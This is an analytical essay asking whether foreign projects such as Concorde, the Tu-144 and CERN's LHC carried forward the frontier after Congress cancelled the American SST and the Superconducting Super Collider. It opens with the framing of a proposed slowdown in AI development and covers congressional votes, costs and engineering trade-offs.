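# Cancelled US Megaprojects: Did Foreign Efforts Carry the Frontier Forward?

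## What does it mean for another country to carry a frontier forward?

In 1971 the United States Congress stopped work on an American supersonic airliner, and in 1993 it stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator then under construction in Texas. Each would have outperformed every other machine of its kind. Other countries continued with similar but less ambitious projects. Britain and France flew Concorde, the Soviet Union flew the Tupolev Tu-144, and CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider. These cases raise the question of whether the world's frontier stops, slows down or only moves to another country when the leader stops.

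"Frontier" here means the best performance anyone in the world has reached with a given kind of machine, on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because one aircraft can be the fastest while another carries the most people. A follower is a country, company or laboratory that works on the same kind of machine as the leader but is behind or has a less ambitious design. The frontier stops if no follower reaches the performance the leader was aiming for. It slows if a follower reaches that performance years later than the leader would have. It changes hands if a follower reaches it at about the time the leader would have, and then goes further.

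Artificial intelligence has made the question topical. In September 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI laboratory, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump replied a day later that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that losing the American edge would threaten national security (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Amodei shares some of this worry, and presents the slowdown as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. The worry combines two predictions. One is that China would reach the point where the Americans eased off, and the other is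 that it would then go further, which a country that catches up does not necessarily do.

### The supersonic airliner

A supersonic transport, or SST, is an airliner that cruises faster than sound. President Kennedy committed the United States to building one in June 1963, after the Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership had announced theirs. He wanted it to succeed commercially and to be "superior to that being built in any country". *Supersonic Cruise Technology* (McLean, 1985), a history published by NASA, recounts that Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with the 2707. The aircraft was to weigh 675,000 pounds (about 306 tonnes) and cruise at nearly 1,800 miles an hour. When Congress withdrew the money in the spring of 1971, after a close Senate vote, prototypes of the Soviet Tu-144 and the Anglo-French Concorde had been flying for two years, and no American prototype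 had flown. The United States led in design, because the 2707 was to be larger and faster than either rival, a choice McLean describes as a decision to leapfrog them.

Engineers state such speeds as a Mach number, the speed of the aircraft divided by the local speed of sound. Sound travels at about 760 miles an hour at sea level but only about 660 at 36,000 feet, where the air is colder. At that height, Mach 2.7, the cruising speed planned for the 2707, is about 1,780 miles an hour, and Mach 2, roughly Concorde's speed, is about 1,320. Designing for the higher speed is harder than the difference suggests, because air that piles up against the nose of an aircraft gets hotter, and the rise in temperature grows with the square of the Mach number. The air reaches roughly 120 °C at Mach 2 and 260 °C at Mach 2.7. The aluminium alloys of ordinary airliners can withstand 120 °C but not 260 °C. McLean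 lists temperature and materials among the problems the foreign designers did not have to face.

An aircraft creates pressure disturbances that spread at the speed of sound. When the aircraft flies slower than that, they travel ahead of it, and the air begins to part before it arrives. A supersonic aircraft outruns them, so the air changes pressure abruptly across thin sheets called shock waves, which trail back from the aircraft in a cone. Where the cone meets the ground, people hear a sonic boom, which McLean likens to a thunderclap. The cone travels with the aircraft and sweeps over everyone beneath the supersonic part of the route, not just those near where it passes Mach 1. The boom therefore limits where an SST can fly, which in turn limits how many SSTs airlines would want to buy.

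Shock waves also explain much of a supersonic aircraft's fuel use. Making them takes energy, which the engines must supply by overcoming extra drag. An aircraft in level flight needs lift equal to its weight, and its ratio of lift to drag determines how much thrust it needs to get that lift. The ratio is about 17 for a large subsonic jet and 7 for an airliner at Mach 2, so an aircraft weighing 350,000 pounds needs about 21,000 pounds of thrust at the subsonic ratio and 50,000 at the supersonic one. The work the engines do over a mile is the thrust times the distance, so the supersonic aircraft needs about 2.4 times the energy per mile. Jet engines turn fuel into work more efficiently at high speed, which offsets part of the difference. But the extra fuel adds weight, which requires more lift and creates more drag, and it also displaces passengers.

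American bomber designers had run into this problem before the airlines did. The B-58 could reach Mach 2 only in short dashes, and by McLean's account it spent 500 of its first 10,000 flying hours at supersonic speed. A 1955 design for a later bomber, the B-70, weighed more than 750,000 pounds, including 191,000 pounds of wing-tip tanks that the crew would drop on the way, but it would have flown supersonic only on the final run to the target. The Air Force rejected it. Two government aerodynamicists, Eggers and Syvertson, then showed that a body in the right place under the wing would make the aircraft's shock wave push the wing upward. The redesigned B-70 cruised at Mach 3 on that principle, though McLean adds that nobody conclusively proved it got the full predicted benefit. Long supersonic flight was possible, but designers had very little weight to spare.

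### The proton collider

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was designed for a ring-shaped tunnel 87 kilometres around, near Waxahachie, south of Dallas. Construction began in 1991. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, when cost estimates were still rising and contractors had bored more than 22 kilometres of tunnel. By then, CERN was working on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine of the same type for a 27-kilometre tunnel it already owned. The LHC started up in 2008, and in 2012 physicists there announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in the 1960s.

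A proton collider sends two beams of protons round a ring in opposite directions and crosses them inside detectors. When two protons collide, some of their energy of motion turns into the mass of new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. Physicists measure this energy in teraelectronvolts (TeV). The SSC was designed to reach 40 TeV, 20 from each beam, which is equivalent to the mass of about 43,000 protons. The LHC has reached 13.6 TeV. Protons are made of quarks and gluons, and a new particle forms when one of these from each proton collides, usually carrying only a small share of its proton's energy. A 40 TeV machine would therefore search for new particles with masses equivalent to a few TeV, and rarely for anything much heavier.

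Energy is what makes these machines so big. Magnets bend the protons round the ring, and the more energy the protons have, the harder they are to bend. As a rule of thumb,

beam energy (TeV) ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field (tesla) × bending radius (kilometres).

A 20 TeV beam needs a bending radius of about ten kilometres with magnets of about 6.6 tesla, the strength planned for the SSC. A smaller tunnel needs stronger magnets to reach the same energy. CERN, which had a smaller tunnel, used stronger magnets and still accepted a lower energy.

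The other figure that matters is luminosity, a measure of how many collisions a machine can produce per second in a given area. Physicists express the likelihood of a process as a cross-section, the size of the target that one proton effectively presents to another. The number of events per second equals the luminosity times the cross-section. At the SSC's planned luminosity of 10³³ per square centimetre per second, a rare process with a cross-section of 10⁻³⁹ square centimetres would happen once in a million seconds, or about ten times in a typical running year of ten million seconds. CERN's designers chose ten times that luminosity for the LHC, which would produce about a hundred such events a year. A hundred events are much easier to make out than ten, which may be lost among ordinary collisions that look similar.

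Higher luminosity can make up for lower energy, up to a point. A proton's constituents occasionally carry a large share of its energy, so a machine that produces far more collisions will produce more of these high-energy ones. But no number of collisions will yield a particle heavier than the total energy allows, and at very high rates many collisions overlap in the detector. Still, because both energy and luminosity matter, there is no single measure of which collider is better. The SSC was designed to have three times the LHC's energy but a tenth of its luminosity.

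### Four tests

"Did the foreigners carry on?" is too loose a question for machines like these, because the answer changes with what one counts as carrying on. Four narrower tests do better:

- *Existence*: somebody abroad built a working machine of the same kind.
- *Specification*: that machine matched the cancelled design on the measures that defined it, such as speed and size for an airliner or energy for a collider.
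- *Purpose*: the foreign machine did what the cancelled one was for.
- *Continuation*: a better successor followed.

Suppose a country cancels an icebreaker designed to break ice three metres thick and keep a northern port open all winter. A neighbour then launches one that can break two metres. The neighbour passes on existence but fails on specification. Whether its ship meets the purpose depends on how thick the ice gets along the route. If the ice is seldom thicker than two metres, the port stays open, and the cancelled ship was more powerful than the job required. If the ice reaches two and a half metres every February, the port shuts for a month, and the neighbour has done most of the job. Continuation depends on what the neighbour does when the ship wears out. It may build a stronger one or not replace it at all.

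Purpose is the most debatable test, because a big project usually has several. Kennedy called for an aircraft that would succeed commercially and beat the foreign competition, and a foreign airliner could serve only the first purpose. Physicists wanted the SSC partly to find the Higgs boson and partly to see what else might appear at energies nobody had reached. The LHC could find the Higgs but could explore only part of that energy range.

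### Two clocks

The tests leave out time, which can be measured in two ways. The lag is the time from the American cancellation to a stated foreign achievement, and anyone can calculate it from two published dates. The delay to the world is harder to find, because it runs from a counterfactual date to the foreign achievement. The counterfactual date is when the American machine would probably have run had Congress not cancelled it.

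Suppose the icebreaker's owner cancelled it in 2000 and the neighbour's ship entered service in 2010. The lag is ten years. If the cancelled ship would have sailed in 2006, the delay is four years, because the world waited that much longer than it had to. If the shipyard was in serious trouble and would not have delivered until 2012, the lag is still ten years but the delay is minus two. The neighbour would have been first anyway, and the port waited no longer because of the cancellation. In general, the delay equals the lag minus the years of work that remained at the cancellation. When a project was nowhere near completion, a long lag may therefore mean only a short delay, or none.

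Each test has its own lag. In the example, the lag for existence is ten years, while the lag for specification is still growing because nobody has built a ship that can cut three metres of ice. A lag can also be negative. The Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968 and Concorde on 2 March 1969, both more than two years before the Senate voted to end the American programme. The cancellation therefore cannot have delayed the world's first supersonic airliner, though it may have delayed one as fast and as large as Boeing's.

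The cancellation may also affect when the foreign machine appears. With its American rival gone, a foreign project might gain customers, engineers or money from partners who need another project to join. Its government might also be less willing to keep funding it without a competitor. If either happened, the foreign machine would have appeared on a different date had the Americans continued, so the simple subtraction gives only a first approximation.

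### Limits of the method

Two main cases can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. They are also not a random sample. Congress is more likely to cancel a project that is late or over budget, so cancelled projects probably had more trouble ahead of them than the average surviving project.

Governments also paid for both. McLean notes that the American aircraft industry could not afford an SST, and that Washington had never before directly financed the development of a commercial aeroplane. Once Congress refused the money, no private owner was ready to finish the work. A technology that companies can fund from their own revenue may fare differently when one government or company loses interest.

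The counterfactual date is the weakest number, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the project had continued. A programme's own schedule is a poor guide. The Federal Aviation Agency, which managed the SST, planned to choose a design by early 1965 at the latest but took until the last day of 1966. Boeing then spent about a year on the swinging wing that had helped it win before abandoning it as too heavy. Recollections are also weak evidence, because the people who know a project best tend to be those who wanted it. Roy Schwitters, who had directed the SSC laboratory, speculated in 2021 that the machine would have found the Higgs boson ten years before CERN did. That may be right, but it assumes that a project already in difficulty would have run fairly smoothly from 1993 onwards. Any estimate of the delay is better stated as a range, and if that range includes zero, the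 record does not establish that there was any delay.

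## Why did Congress cancel the two projects?

The airliner that Congress stopped in 1971 was far more ambitious than the one the government had first requested. President Kennedy announced the programme on 5 June 1963, a day after Pan American ordered six Concordes. He said the government would pay at most $750 million, the manufacturers would pay a quarter of the development cost, and work would stop if the aircraft could not cover its costs. That August the Federal Aviation Agency asked for designs carrying 125 to 160 passengers at Mach 2.2, similar to Concorde. According to *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974), two financial advisers, Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, then told President Johnson that it made no sense to build something only slightly better than Concorde. They also thought a quarter of the cost was too much to ask of the industry and suggested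 a tenth. Johnson took both pieces of advice, which made the design riskier and left the public bearing more of the risk.

Boeing designed the 2707 in titanium, for about 300 passengers, with wings that pivoted in flight. Wings that stick out sideways give more lift at take-off, and wings folded back work better at supersonic speed. Lockheed proposed a fixed, roughly triangular wing as a compromise between the two. The evaluators preferred Boeing's design, partly because it promised less noise near airports and better economy if the aircraft had to fly below the speed of sound over land. But the pivots, with one bearing for each wing, had to carry the whole weight of the aircraft in flight, and the structure around them had to be heavier too. The extra weight reduced the payload or the range, and the larger wings or engines needed to make up for this added still more weight. In October 1968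 Boeing switched to a fixed wing, in a version called the 2707-300. By March 1971 it was planning a first flight for March 1973.

By October 1969, 26 airlines had reserved 122 SSTs, but reservations were cheap. Trans World and Pan American paid $100,000 for each of their first reservations, while one critic in 1971 put the price of a finished SST at up to $60 million. The airlines were also short of money. In the House debate of 18 March 1971, printed in the Congressional Record (1971), John Moss of California pointed out that American Airlines was taking seats out of its new Boeing 747s to make room for a lounge, and that United had let its options on other large jets expire. The reservations show that airlines did not want to be without an SST if their competitors had one, but they are poor evidence that airlines would have bought all 122 aircraft.

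### The votes of 1970 and 1971

For most of the 1960s, Congress easily approved funding for the supersonic transport. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin tried several times to cut the funding, losing 31 to 58 in 1966 and 22 to 58 in December 1969, before he won a year later.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Against the SST | For the SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1969 | Senate | Delete the year's money | 22 | 58 |
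| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Delete the year's money | 52 | 41 |
| 8 December 1970 | House | Accept the Senate's cut | 174 | 213 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Delete further money | 217 | 204 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Restore the money | 51 | 46 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Delete money for a revival | 58 | 37 |

Most of these counts are Bell's. The count for the House vote of March 1971 comes from Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > House > Vote 14*, part of a database of congressional votes, and differs from Bell's by one. The last two Senate results appear in *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971), a Reuter report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The House confirmed its March decision by 215 to 204 on the same day it made it. On 12 May it reversed that decision and redirected $85 million from closing the programme to continuing it, but the Senate struck out the change a week later.

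Bell points to a change in the House's rules. Before 1971, members often voted on amendments by filing past tellers who counted them without taking names, so a member could vote for the SST while opposing it at home. On 18 March the tellers took names. The new rule cannot fully explain the defeat, because the House had also recorded names on 8 December, when the SST won. In March, seven members changing sides would have saved the money in the House, and three would have done so in the Senate. With margins this thin, any one of several grievances may have been enough to tip the result.

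Accounts of the sum spent range from $800 million to about $1 billion, mainly because the lower figure is roughly the development spending, while the higher one includes the cost of cancellation. Jack Edwards of Alabama, a supporter, told the House on 18 March that the government had spent $860 million. Paying off Boeing and General Electric, which was building the engines, would cost another $119 million, for a total of $979 million. Refunding $59 million to the airlines that had put in risk money brings the total to just over $1 billion. In May the Senate approved payments to manufacturers and airlines by 92 votes to 3. Another supporter quoted $1.11 billion, which included private money.

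### Noise, ozone and money

The government knew early on that the sonic boom would cause trouble. To find out how much, it flew military fighters over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed 1,254 times in five months of 1964. Residents sent in 15,452 complaints and 4,901 damage claims, and 27 per cent of them said they could not accept such booms permanently. The boom grows with an aircraft's size and weight, so the decision to outdo Concorde had made this problem worse too. In April 1970 the government proposed to ban civil supersonic flight over the United States. The ban would address the complaints, but it would also close the coast-to-coast routes to an aircraft that needed hundreds of sales. By the time of the votes, the boom was probably hurting the SST's finances more than its reputation.

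Airport noise was harder to avoid. Boeing estimated that the SST would produce 124 decibels to the side of the runway, on a scale adjusted for annoyance, compared with 108 for existing jets. (Under the flight path, a mile beyond the runway, it would have been quieter than a 707 because it would have climbed more steeply.) Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a review of the programme for President Nixon, said that one SST taking off would be like fifty jets taking off at once. Every ten decibels multiply the power of the sound by ten, so a gap of 16 means about 40 times the power, which is not far from Garwin's figure. But Garwin's critics were right to object to the comparison, because people hear ten decibels as roughly a doubling in loudness. Even so, the SST would have sounded about three times as loud as existing jets.

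Leo Beranek, an acoustics expert who supported the SST, estimated that making it meaningfully quieter would increase the production aircraft's weight from 750,000 pounds to nearly 800,000. That increase was about equal to its entire expected payload. By March 1971 the manufacturers had designed a quieter engine, and supporters told the House that the noise problem was solved. But the new engine had not been built, and the prototypes would not have used it.

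Damage to the ozone layer was the most alarming objection to the SST and the least certain. The plane would cruise at about 65,000 feet, in the stratosphere, where the air mixes so little vertically that exhaust can stay for one to three years. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a House committee in March 1971 that water vapour from a large fleet would thin the ozone layer enough to cause 10,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg of the National Center for Atmospheric Research replied that the loss was about what a traveller experiences going from Washington to Boulder, Colorado, which is a mile higher, and that only one person in 20,000 would be affected. This was a weak rebuttal, since one in 20,000 Americans was 10,000 people. McDonald himself was easier to attack than his argument, because he had once testified about unidentified flying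 objects, and Tim Lee Carter of Kentucky read that testimony to the House.

Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, made a more drastic estimate, calculating that 500 SSTs could halve the ozone within a year. Bell takes this estimate from a newspaper report of 30 May, after the last vote, so it is unlikely to have affected the outcome. In March, Congress faced a serious possibility of ozone loss that nobody could confirm or rule out.

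Supporters responded that the prototypes should be judged separately from the fleet. In his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon promised that production would not begin until the government had satisfied all the environmental concerns. Supporters argued that two prototypes making 100 hours of test flights could do no harm and would answer the open questions. Opponents doubted that two aircraft could reveal much about the effects of 500. Bell also notes a weakness in the plan for the government to recover its money through a royalty of about $4 million on each aircraft sold, which would cover its investment at 300 sales. If there was a real chance that production would never start, the government might never receive those royalties. For comparison, Boeing had sold 673 of its 707s, which could fly anywhere, since 1958.

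Sixteen prominent economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, issued statements expressing reservations. Samuelson told the Senate that the $800 million already spent was no reason to continue, since by that logic the case for continuing would be even stronger after $1.8 billion. He was responding to what became the supporters' main argument, that the country could have two prototypes for $1.3 billion or nothing for $1 billion. That argument was partly sound, because only the remaining cost should count, and the remaining cost of the prototypes was about $300 million. But the prototypes would not carry passengers, and Garwin's review had estimated that getting from prototypes to production would cost another $3 billion to $5 billion. The other economic claims were also weak. The Treasury Secretary promised up to $22 billion in foreign trade over twenty years, and critics complained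 that the official figures left out what Americans would spend abroad once they could get there faster.

Boeing did not intend to provide those billions. It had paid for the 747's development itself but had resisted paying even a quarter of the SST's. In late 1969 the Department of Transportation tightened the noise requirement by 12 decibels, which meant a heavier engine and wing. Boeing then told the department that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production, and that the government would have to pay for any further changes. Boeing's judgement seems better evidence of the aircraft's prospects than the letters from interested banks that supporters in the House were still citing in March 1971.

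In 1974 Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress, asking why they had voted as they did. Firm supporters and firm opponents of the SST both tended to credit the environmental movement with its defeat. Members who had switched from support to opposition more often said it cost too much or other things needed the money more. The switchers' answers matter most because Proxmire had gained 30 votes in a year. However, the answers are recollections from people who chose to reply, and politicians may prefer to be remembered as careful with money. Bell concludes that neither the economic nor the environmental case would have been enough on its own.

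The economic and environmental cases were also hard to separate. Hugh Scott, the Republican leader in the Senate, wrote to Bell that concessions to the environmental complaints had spoiled the economics. His claim fits the engineering, since keeping the sonic boom away from land shrank the market, and quieting the engines added weight that left less capacity for passengers.

### The Super Collider

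The collider, like the airliner, began partly as a response to European competition. In 1983 physicists at CERN found the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force, and the *New York Times* ran an editorial headed "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero". That summer a panel advising the Department of Energy recommended that the United States build a far larger proton collider and abandon a smaller one already under construction at Brookhaven, on Long Island. President Reagan approved the project in January 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. Its planned energy was more than twenty times that of the Tevatron, then the world's most powerful collider, at Fermilab near Chicago.

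In November 1988 the department chose the site in Texas. Fermilab had also bid, and its existing accelerators could have fed protons into the new ring. In Texas everything had to be new, including the laboratory and its staff. The designers there soon became worried about the magnets. Protons enter a collider's main ring at a fraction of their final energy, when the magnetic field is weak and its imperfections matter most. Calculations suggested that too many protons would hit the walls before the machine could accelerate them, so the laboratory widened the opening through the magnets from four centimetres to five and doubled the energy at which protons would enter the ring, from 1 TeV to 2. The ring grew from 83 to 87 kilometres. In 1991 the department estimated the cost at about $8.25 billion.

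Two years later the estimated cost passed $10 billion. President Clinton supported the project but proposed spreading the work over three more years, which would lower the annual bill but raise the total, because the laboratory would have to pay its staff for longer. Part of the apparent growth arose because the 1987 estimate was in constant dollars, while the later ones included inflation. Even after adjusting for that, the cost had risen steeply in six years, and the main ring was still years from completion.

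The House voted to end the collider in June 1992, by 232 to 181, but the Senate saved it. In June 1993 the House voted against it again, by 280 to 150. The Senate again voted to continue, but in October the House rejected the compromise by 282 to 143, and Congress used that year's money to close the project down. By then about $2 billion had been spent, and contractors had bored between a quarter and a third of the main tunnel. The 1993 House margins of 130 and 139 votes were much wider than those that ended the SST, so removing one complaint probably would not have saved the collider in the House.

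*Tunnel Visions* (Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, 2015), the fullest history of the collider, gives management a large share of the blame. The physicists were used to building accelerators in close teams and improving the design as they went. The Department of Energy wanted the formal controls of a large defence contract, and it brought in managers and firms from that world. The two groups got on badly. In February 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the collider was over budget and behind schedule, and that the laboratory still had no fully working system for comparing its spending with its progress. The lack of such a system was arguably more damaging than the overrun, because members of Congress who might have accepted a high price could not find out what the price was.

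Foreign money would have helped both financially and politically. The department was counting on about $1.7 billion from abroad, but India offered $50 million, and Japan, the main hope, never committed. In a 2016 article in *Physics Today*, Riordan called the project "a bridge too far". He argued that it was beyond the capacity of American particle physicists to manage, and that a smaller collider would have been much more achievable. Defenders have replied that the collider was pursued as an international project, which the Americans never meant to undertake alone. That reply shows that officials saw the problem, but not that they had a solution. Washington looked hard for partners, but mostly after it had chosen the energy, the site and the management, and it was offering other countries a share of the cost of an American laboratory.

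In the same week of June 1993 that the House rejected the collider, it kept the space station by a single vote. The vote was 216 to 215 on a bill that authorised $12.7 billion over seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funding for Space Station*. The two projects were funded through different spending bills, so ending one did not automatically pay for the other. Still, people often describe them as rivals, and members may well have felt that they could afford only one giant project with much of its work in Texas. The station was not cheaper, but it had contractors in many states, and Canada, Japan and a group of European countries had signed an agreement to take part. The collider had neither advantage to the same degree, which suggests that cost was not the only reason Congress cancelled it.

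The end of the Cold War is the hardest cause to weigh because it coincided with pressure to cut the federal deficit. With the Cold War over, Congress had one less reason to spend on national prestige, and the House first voted against the collider six months after the Soviet Union dissolved. But the deficit was about $290 billion in 1992, and voters that November elected many new members who had promised to cut it. The deficit alone might have been enough to make Congress cancel the projects.

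### Who would pay, and who would lead

In both cases, Congress stopped funding a machine that had no assured paying customer. Airlines were willing to pay deposits on the SST, but its manufacturer would not pay for production. The Superconducting Super Collider had nothing to sell, so its closest equivalent to customers was the governments that agreed to fund it, and in 1993 the only large one was trying to withdraw.

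Congress did not intend either decision to end work on the technology. McLean records that NASA ran a research programme on supersonic cruise flight from 1971 to 1981, and that manufacturers contributed their own staff and money. John Rhodes of Arizona, a senior House Republican who voted against the SST, said he hoped the United States would build one eventually. Fermilab kept running its Tevatron collider. John Seiberling of Ohio came closest to proposing a wider halt. His resolution, which the House did not pass, called for an international conference on the SST's environmental effects and a suspension of development until governments had dealt with them.

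The SST's supporters argued throughout that foreigners would take the lead. When Nixon approved the prototypes in 1969, he said the question was whether the world would fly in American supersonic airliners or in those of other nations. In March 1971 unions and manufacturers paid for newspaper advertisements showing the Tu-144. Tom Steed of Oklahoma told the House that the country was in a game of stud poker with Britain, France and the Soviet Union, had paid for four cards, and ought to see the fifth. Some supporters also claimed that an American SST would be cleaner, because other countries cared less about environmental damage.

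Opponents argued that foreign SSTs would not matter, though they seldom denied that the planes would fly. Sidney Yates of Illinois, who proposed the amendment that ended the funding, told the House that a British airline official had put Concorde's operating costs at twice those of the 747, and that Concorde's builders were about to meet to decide whether to continue production. H. R. Gross of Iowa had suggested in 1968 that the United States let the British and French take the risk, and copy the design if it worked. The SST office warned that the American share of the jet market outside the communist countries would fall by 15 percentage points if Europe succeeded with Concorde and a family of ordinary jets. Opponents answered that the United States would still have 69 per cent of that market.

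In 1993 Clinton made a similar appeal for the collider, writing to the House that abandoning it would compromise American leadership in basic science. The argument had nearly worked in 1971, but this time it had little effect on the House. The rival was now CERN, a laboratory run by friendly countries, where many American physicists already worked. Losing the lead to CERN hurt the physicists' pride and perhaps their careers, but it was hard to present as a danger to the country.

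## How far did Concorde and the Tu-144 carry supersonic passenger flight?

When the SST's supporters warned Congress in March 1971 that foreigners would take the lead in supersonic travel, both the Tu-144 and Concorde had already reached their cruising speeds after two years of test flights. Magruder (1971), who ran the American programme at the Department of Transportation, told a House subcommittee on 1 March that the Concorde prototypes had made 188 flights by the end of 1970, 98 of them partly supersonic. They had spent only about 12 of their 376 flying hours at cruising speed, so much testing remained, but the Americans were only about to start assembling the first major section of a prototype.

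Neither Concorde nor the Tu-144, then, took up work that the Americans had abandoned. When the American project was cancelled, it was still unclear whether the two aircraft would succeed in service, and whether anyone would build an airliner as large and fast as Boeing's design.

### A treaty with no way out

Britain wanted a supersonic airliner largely because it had lost the market for ordinary jets. Its Comet entered service in 1952, six years before the Boeing 707, but two Comets broke up in flight because of metal fatigue, and by the time the aircraft returned in 1958 the Americans had most of the orders. The official who then headed the aviation ministry later recalled that Britain had to "go above the speed of sound, or leave" the market, according to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A British committee began work on the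 idea in 1956 and in 1959 recommended two aircraft, one for crossing oceans and a slower one for short routes. Some of its industry members doubted that either would pay.

The French company Sud-Aviation had arrived at a similar design on its own, and on 29 November 1962 the British and French governments signed a treaty to develop an airliner together. The treaty had no clause allowing either to withdraw without the other's consent. Britain tried to leave two years later, but France refused. By then the estimated cost had doubled, and the British state airline BOAC had reserved six of the planned American SSTs because it doubted that Concorde would have the range to cross the Atlantic.

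Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, later said his government gave in because its advisers expected France to win in the International Court of Justice. The court would probably have made Britain pay half the development cost whether or not it took part. Half was then about £190 million. On those figures, leaving would have cost Britain as much as staying and given it no aircraft, so even a minister who thought Concorde a bad investment had reason to continue. The government was also hoping to join the European Common Market, and a lawsuit with France would not have helped its application. McLean thinks the missing clause probably saved the project. Congress, by contrast, had to approve money for the American SST every year, so opponents could end the project by winning a single vote.

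### Aluminium and Mach 2

Concorde's designers chose a speed of about Mach 2 so that they could build in aluminium, which every airliner manufacturer knew how to use. A. E. Russell of the Bristol Aircraft Company thought the faster American designs suffered from "self-inflicted difficulty". The engine, the Olympus, was also developed from an existing military one. Even so, the aircraft fell short of its first specification. The planned cruising speed dropped from Mach 2.2 to about Mach 2.05, or 1,350 miles an hour, and the expected load on Atlantic flights fell from 128 passengers to between 90 and 100.

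Concorde's designers had little room for error in its weight. *The Rise & Fall Of The SST* (Goebel, 2025) gives a maximum take-off weight of 408,000 pounds and an empty weight of 173,500, which left 234,500 pounds for fuel and passengers. Full tanks held about 211,000 pounds of fuel. The remaining 23,000 pounds or so, less than 6 per cent of the take-off weight, was enough for about 100 passengers and their luggage. If the designers had underestimated the empty weight by one per cent, Concorde would have carried seven fewer passengers.

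*Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* lists cost estimates for Concorde that rose from $400 million in 1965 through $770 million, $1.26 billion and $1.75 billion to $2.63 billion by 1975. In 1977 the British government put development at $3.25 billion and added $850 million for production and operating losses. The total, just over $4 billion, is the source of the common claim that Concorde cost ten times its estimate. Development costs alone rose about eightfold, but American consumer prices nearly doubled over the same twelve years, so the real increase was between four and eight times. The increase was larger still relative to the $165 million to $265 million that planners had suggested in the 1950s.

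The schedule slipped less badly. Concorde was supposed to fly in 1967 and carry passengers from mid-1971. It first flew in March 1969, exceeded Mach 1 that October and reached Mach 2 in November 1970. The two airlines that bought it both began service on 21 January 1976, thirteen years after the treaty. The planners had allowed between eight and nine.

### Concorde in service

British Airways first flew Concorde to Bahrain, and Air France first flew it to Rio de Janeiro by way of Dakar. Supersonic passenger service to the United States began with flights to Washington on 24 May 1976, and flights to New York followed in late 1977. Goebel gives the 1976 date for Washington, but McLean and *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* both give 24 May 1977. These two sources are not independent, because McLean cites *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* for this passage.

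The factories built twenty Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft, and fourteen carried paying passengers. The two state-owned airlines bought nine at $80 million each. The total, $720 million, was less than a fifth of what the programme had cost by 1977. The governments let them have the other five for almost nothing. No other airline bought one, and production ended in 1979.

Concorde worked technically. It crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of a subsonic jet and had no fatal accident in its first 24 years. According to McLean, it carried 400,000 passengers and flew 25 million miles in its first three years, in nearly 30,000 flying hours. Each of the nine aircraft therefore flew for only about three hours a day. An airline pays for an aircraft whether or not it is flying, so an expensive one that flies so little has little chance of covering its cost.

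In its early years Concorde flew with slightly under 50 per cent of its seats filled on average across all routes, though the figure was about 70 per cent on the North Atlantic. Goebel estimates that it burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and fuel prices rose steeply between its design and its first passenger flights. British Airways later made a profit on its London to New York route, but only by leaving out the cost of developing the aircraft and most of the cost of buying them.

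Concorde therefore passes the test of existence and part of the test of purpose. It gave travellers on a few routes what the American aircraft was supposed to give them on many, but it did not succeed commercially, as Kennedy had also asked. Its sponsors had other aims too, and *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* credits the project with preserving the British and French aircraft industries and teaching them to work together. Airbus, which began soon afterwards and became Boeing's main competitor, may have benefited from that. It also learned not to repeat Concorde's arrangement of complete assembly lines in both countries, and instead had each country build different parts and assembled them in one place. Airbus's first head, Henri Ziegler, had described Concorde in 1966 as a hastily launched "prestige program".

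The manufacturers considered an improved version, the Concorde B, with more fuel and with engines that could take off without afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust and are very loud. It would still have used far more fuel than a subsonic jet, and they never built it. On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal while taking off from Paris. A tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, and the aircraft crashed in flames, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Concorde returned to service in November 2001, during a slump in air travel. Air France stopped flying it in May 2003, and British Airways carried its last Concorde passengers on 24 October. No supersonic airliner replaced it, so the top speed of passenger flight fell.

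### The Tu-144

The Tu-144 looked so much like Concorde that Western newspapers called it "Concordski". Soviet agents had obtained much material about Concorde, including, by Goebel's account, a full set of blueprints. Andrei Tupolev said in 1966 that the design also borrowed the principle of the American B-70 bomber, whose own shock wave helped hold it up. The Tu-144 was larger than Concorde and, on paper, slightly faster, with 140 seats, a cruising speed of Mach 2.2 and a range of 4,000 miles.

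Because the production version was so different, McLean suspects that the Soviet Union built the first prototype mainly to fly before Concorde did. In the prototype, all four engines sat together under the fuselage, which pushed the landing gear out into the wings, where it took up space for fuel. Moving the engines outwards and putting the landing gear between them made room for another 40,000 pounds of fuel. The redesigned version flew in mid-1972, three and a half years after the prototype.

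The engines themselves were the greater weakness. They were turbofans, which send part of the air around the hot core, so that it leaves more slowly. This saves fuel at ordinary speeds, but at Mach 2 an engine has to expel its exhaust very fast to produce any thrust. Concorde, which had simpler turbojets, used its afterburners only for take-off and acceleration, while the Tu-144 had to keep its own partly on throughout the cruise. With these engines it could fly only about 2,000 miles, roughly half its design range. A later version, the Tu-144D, had more economical engines and could fly perhaps 3,300 miles.

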